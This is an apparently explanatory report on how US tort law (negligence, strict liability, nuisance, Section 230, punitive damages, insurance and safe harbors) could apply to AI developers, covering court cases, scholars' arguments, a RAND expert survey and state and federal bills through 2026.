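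Weil also favors strict liability because victims may be unable to prove that more testing would have prevented their injuries. Under strict liability, they would need to prove only that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already require less proof of causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

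Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, while the developer collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a feature for answering medical questions earns a developer $20 million a year and is worth another $100 million to patients, but causes $30 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Society gains a net $90 million a year from the feature. Under strict liability the developer loses $10 million a year, so it removes the feature. Under negligence it owes nothing, because it took reasonable care, so it keeps the feature.

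Weil wants the government to subsidize kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidized developer could save money by making its model refuse any question that might lead to a lawsuit. Only subsidies for particular abilities would change that, and these would be very hard to administer.

A narrower rule would apply strict liability only to harm from abnormally dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson, another legal scholar, who defends strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI. A comparison with nuclear power supports such a rule, since developers of both technologies have acknowledged that the technologies could do enormous harm in ways that nobody fully understands. But the Price-Anderson Act also capped the nuclear industry's liability, and a court could not create a similar system for AI.

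Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could draw a line around dangerous abilities, because models that can carry out a whole cyberattack, find flaws in sophisticated code, or find flaws in simple code differ mainly in how much risk they pose. This argument is persuasive for hacking, where defenders need many of the same tools as attackers, but less so for designing new pathogens, which far fewer legitimate users need to do. A statute limited to pathogen design would put much less public benefit at risk.

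### Public nuisance

A public nuisance claim would concern damage to a whole community rather than to individual victims. State and local governments usually bring these suits, and they can ask for a court order to stop the damage or for money to repair it. If criminals used a developer's model to shut down water systems across a state, the state might sue the developer for the cost of restoring them.

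Governments have brought public nuisance suits against the makers of guns and opioids, with mixed results. Indiana's Supreme Court let the city of Gary sue gun makers in 2003, and the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a similar suit by Chicago the next year. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million over its marketing of opioids. The state's Supreme Court overturned the award in 2021, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. A developer that had published its model's weights could make the same argument, but it would be harder to make for a developer that could have suspended the attackers' accounts.

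### The First Amendment

The First Amendment restricts the government, but a company can also raise it as a defense in a private suit, because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that chatbot output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

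The defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway wanted them to explain what made chatbots similar to them. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which raised the possibility that a platform makes no expressive choice of its own when it lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

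*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech group FIRE, argues that Conway overlooked the developer's own rights, because developers make expressive decisions when they train and adjust a model to produce the output they want. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also criticizes the ruling. The critics have a good point about ordinary conversation, since a rule that left chatbot text wholly unprotected would let the government censor what chatbots tell people about politics. But protecting the text would not make developers immune, because people can already be liable for some kinds of speech, such as defamation and deliberate help with a crime.

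In a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped the shooter plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, saying that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

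### Section 230

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter article, notes that the statute does not protect software in general.

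Text written by a model may fall outside this protection because the statute treats anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it, and a chatbot composes its own answers to users' questions. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry or polemics would not be protected, though his remark was not a ruling. A developer would have a better argument for protection if its model had merely quoted another website, and a much worse one if its AI agent had hacked a bank, because the account holders would not be suing over anything the developer had published.

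The two defenses are also hard to combine. If a developer claims First Amendment protection because a model's output expresses the developer's choices, it becomes easier to argue that the output is the developer's own content, which Section 230 does not cover. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the recommendations made by TikTok's algorithm were the company's own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not block a suit over a child's death. Other courts have continued to protect recommendation algorithms, but those algorithms select material that users made, while a chatbot's developer would be seeking protection for text that its own model wrote.

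## What does the report advise, and can liability deter the largest harms?

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey advise developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, train them to limit unsafe behavior, and monitor the models they host for dangerous use. They also advise developers to invest in protecting model weights from theft and to install reasonably robust safeguards against misuse. Their final recommendation, to release models in ways that make the safeguards hard for others to remove, is hardest to follow for a company that publishes its weights.

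The report advises policymakers and safety advocates to publish good safety procedures and have industry bodies adopt them formally, because courts use industry custom as evidence of reasonable care. Careful companies can therefore put legal pressure on careless ones without a new statute.

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey also suggest that lawmakers clarify or change the liability rules, because uncertainty could make some developers too cautious and lead others to ignore the legal risk. Lawmakers could set minimum safety requirements for AI development that especially threatens national security or public welfare, partly because a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough.

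### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets runs a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected payout is at most $20 million. A $100 million safeguard that removed the risk would benefit society by far more than it cost, but the developer would lose money by installing it. A developer with $500 billion in assets would have an expected payout of up to $500 million, so it would have good reason to install the same safeguard. Liability is therefore weakest as a deterrent when a company with modest assets builds a very dangerous model.

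Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer that would go bankrupt either way gains nothing by reducing a possible $5 trillion harm to $1 trillion. Under negligence, taking that extra care might persuade a jury that the company owes nothing.

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and must choose among three safety programs. The table lists Ramakrishnan's cost and risk figures, along with a calculation of what the developer would expect to pay under strict liability.

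| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Expected payout | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

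Society does best with the comprehensive program, but under strict liability the basic one is cheapest for the developer. A negligence rule would lead to more care if juries accepted the advanced program as reasonable, because the developer would then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if juries accepted only the comprehensive program, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. So Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can give better incentives here, but it may still produce much less care than society needs. Executives who fear for their jobs and reputations might choose a safer program than the one that costs the developer least.

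Liability can make a developer more reckless after a disaster. Ramakrishnan describes a company that expects a ruinous judgment and races to build a more powerful model that might earn enough to save it. If the model fails, the company loses little, because it was already heading for bankruptcy.

### Risks that developers discount or avoid studying

How much the threat of liability deters a developer depends on how risky it believes its own model is. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warn that some developers might discount serious risks because of idiosyncratic views. If the developer with $20 billion in assets believed that the risk was 0.001% instead of 0.1%, it would expect to pay at most $200,000.

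Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this problem to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. A safety requirement for all developers would avoid this problem because it wouldn't depend on each developer's own estimate of the risk.

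Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a developer from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that investigates a danger creates evidence that its model can cause harm and that the company knew this, which could expose it to punitive damages. The same records might help prove that the company took care, but its lawyers can't be sure how a jury would read them. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products have a similar incentive not to investigate, but regulators can require them to test their products or report dangers. Few such rules apply to AI developers. Outsiders can't easily make up for missing tests, because developers' practices are often highly opaque, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI development.

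The way a company releases its model also affects how much evidence exists. A developer that hosts its model may have logs of what a criminal did with it, but if the criminal downloads published weights, the victims may never prove which model was involved. A developer could therefore reduce its risk of liability by publishing the weights, which is the more dangerous form of release. Under negligence, it would still have to consider that a jury might find the release itself careless.

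Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had failed to look for such incidents, disclose them or hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, officers and directors who had not hired evaluators could be personally liable. These changes would make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of risks, but Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough. He also wants a legal duty to investigate risks, with independent experts checking the work before harm occurs.

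This is a change from 2024, when Ramakrishnan wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. Ramakrishnan now says they are emerging.

### Ball's doubts about tort law

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, is more skeptical of tort law in general. Ball (2025) objects in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that in the few tort cases that reach a jury, similar injuries can lead to very different awards. That makes it hard for a company to estimate what a given risk should cost it.

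Ball also cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid in tort litigation, while the rest goes to lawyers and administrative costs. A federal program for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85% to victims. These figures are a strong argument against using tort law to compensate people, but a weaker one against using it to deter harm, because a company loses the same amount whoever receives the money.

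For catastrophes, the more important objection is Ball's argument in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that managers tend to set extreme risks aside because the possible costs are too large to plan for. If that is right, raising damages further would change little.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, views liability more favorably. It argues that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know best how to reduce risk cheaply. This is a good reason to use liability for harms that companies can foresee and afford to compensate, but a weaker one for a catastrophe that a company could not pay for or does not believe will happen.

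### Punitive damages for harms nobody could pay for

Gabriel Weil proposes to address the insolvency problem by making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he suggests that a court hearing a case about a smaller accident could add punitive damages for the larger disaster the same conduct might have caused.

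In the earlier example, a 0.1% risk of a $1 trillion harm has an expected cost of $1 billion. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first. Punitive damages of $10 billion for that accident would raise the developer's expected liability to the full $1 billion (0.1 × $10 billion), and a company with $20 billion in assets could pay them. If the chance of a smaller accident were only 1%, the damages would have to be $100 billion, which the company couldn't pay.

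Weil concedes that the proposal would work poorly if developers expected few such warnings. A company might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might stop a model from stealing small sums but do nothing about its ability to attack a power grid. Weil would therefore base the award largely on how closely the two risks are linked, which a court would find very hard to estimate.

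Existing law is another obstacle. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing the amount on injuries that never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. A $10 billion award over an accident that caused $50 million of damage would be 200 times the damage. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts, but a statute would still have to satisfy the Constitution.

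### Compulsory insurance

A state could also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Weil argues that this would give the insurer, a more cautious company, a say in whether to train or release a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) compares this to car insurance, where safe drivers can get discounts. An AI developer could similarly pay lower premiums if it met safety standards.

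Insurance would also make more money available to victims. With a $100 billion policy, the developer with $20 billion in assets could cover up to $120 billion, and the expected payout would rise from $20 million to $120 million, still only 12% of the expected harm. But the developer would pay a premium every year, even without an accident, and this regular cost might influence managers more than the remote chance of a lawsuit.

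Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers typically cap their coverage and may be unable to price unprecedented catastrophes. Some scholars also think people overstate how well insurers monitor their customers. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day care providers and many others unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. If the same happened with AI, a strict insurance requirement would effectively ban the riskiest models. Some people would welcome that, but a legislature should make that decision openly, not leave it to insurers.

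### Safe harbors

Ball proposes that the government authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. AI Frontiers describes a similar California bill, SB 813, which would have shielded developers that complied with third-party standards.

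This arrangement could improve safety before anyone is hurt, which liability does only indirectly. It could also reduce the fear of creating evidence, since a protected company would have less to lose by studying how people might misuse its model. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection would weaken the incentive to do more than the standard requires, a serious drawback while safety methods are still developing quickly. The result would depend heavily on how demanding the certifiers were, and developers might prefer lenient ones. Ball proposes safeguards to keep certifiers from competing on leniency.

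The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would require much less of developers in return for protection from liability. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), these harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. OpenAI had backed the bill by April.

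Under that version of the bill, a merely careless developer could escape liability for a disaster but still be liable for a small accident. Publishing a safety protocol is useful, but it is a poor substitute for following a good one, and the bill would remove the incentive to take reasonable care where the possible harm is greatest.

### RAND's survey of experts

In January and February 2025, Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds (three in this study) and can revise their views after seeing how the group responded.

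The experts rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and became more skeptical about feasibility as the study went on. They found incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were among the least promising. The experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

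ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the study gives average effectiveness scores of 3.3 for measures aimed at developers, 3.0 for nonmalicious users and 2.3 for malicious users. These scores may be inaccurate, because the summary lists the number of experts as 16 instead of 24.

RAND's published takeaways don't place liability in either the most promising or the least promising category, so the study gives little direct support to either side of the debate about tort law. The experts' preference for incentives to find and disclose risks fits Ramakrishnan's concern that lawsuits discourage both. A low rating for mandatory audits may partly reflect doubt that politicians would adopt them, and doesn't show that audits would fail to make AI safer.

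### What lawmakers have done since 2024

California has passed two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. One of them, AB 316, prevents a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. It does not create a new form of liability, and the injured person must still prove the rest of the case.

SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Only California's attorney general can enforce it, but it could still affect private lawsuits. A victim could compare a company's published framework with what the company actually did. The reporting rules also partly counteract the incentive to hide problems, although they do little to make companies look for them.

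New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. AI Frontiers described an earlier version with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law reduced these to $1 million and $3 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of legislation through June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found a wider pattern among the states in which the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

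The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would allow product liability suits against AI developers in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it would override state law only where the two conflict, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an article by the law firm Leake Andersson. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *AI LEAD Act*, says that a company using someone else's AI system could also be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article still lists the bill as a proposal, and it will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

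The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has written model bills for states to adopt. Alex Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes caused by their most advanced models. The bill, summarized in the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations if they caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

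This model bill covers much the same disasters as the Illinois bill but takes the opposite approach to liability, which would help victims who couldn't prove carelessness. But the summary includes no insurance requirement, so a developer with $20 billion in assets could still pay only a fraction of a $1 trillion loss.

The Institute published a second model bill in July 2026. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would declare advanced models to be products and require developers to keep safety records for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce the records, a court could assume the missing records would have hurt its case. This would discourage developers from destroying evidence. Courts would also consider how well a developer had tested its model, so skipping the tests would be risky too. Both bills are proposals that a state legislature would have to pass.

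Federal lawmakers could still override much of this state activity. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state statute. In 2026, CSIS still described a federal framework that would override state laws as a government goal.

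For injured people, it matters whether such a framework would block ordinary tort claims as well as new AI statutes. Congress could treat the two differently. Ball's draft federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would reinforce the common law while establishing a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state AI rules.

### Could the White House commitments count as evidence?

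Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies' commitments are voluntary, so breaking them would not by itself violate a statute.

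They could still become evidence of reasonable care. This is an inference from how courts treat industry custom, and no court has ruled on it. If the six companies carry out regular audits, a victim could argue that a comparable developer that refused one was careless. The argument would be stronger if the audits had found problems that the companies then fixed than if each company had merely hired an auditor to meet a deadline. But a small developer might persuade a jury that practices suited to Google were unreasonable for a company of its size.

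An audit would also create evidence about the company that commissioned it. A clean report could support the company's defense, while a warning that executives ignored could support punitive damages. A company worried about this might give auditors a narrow assignment, or hire them through its lawyers, hoping to keep the findings confidential. The new standards would better counter this incentive to avoid bad news if they required auditors to examine particular dangers and report their findings to someone outside the company.
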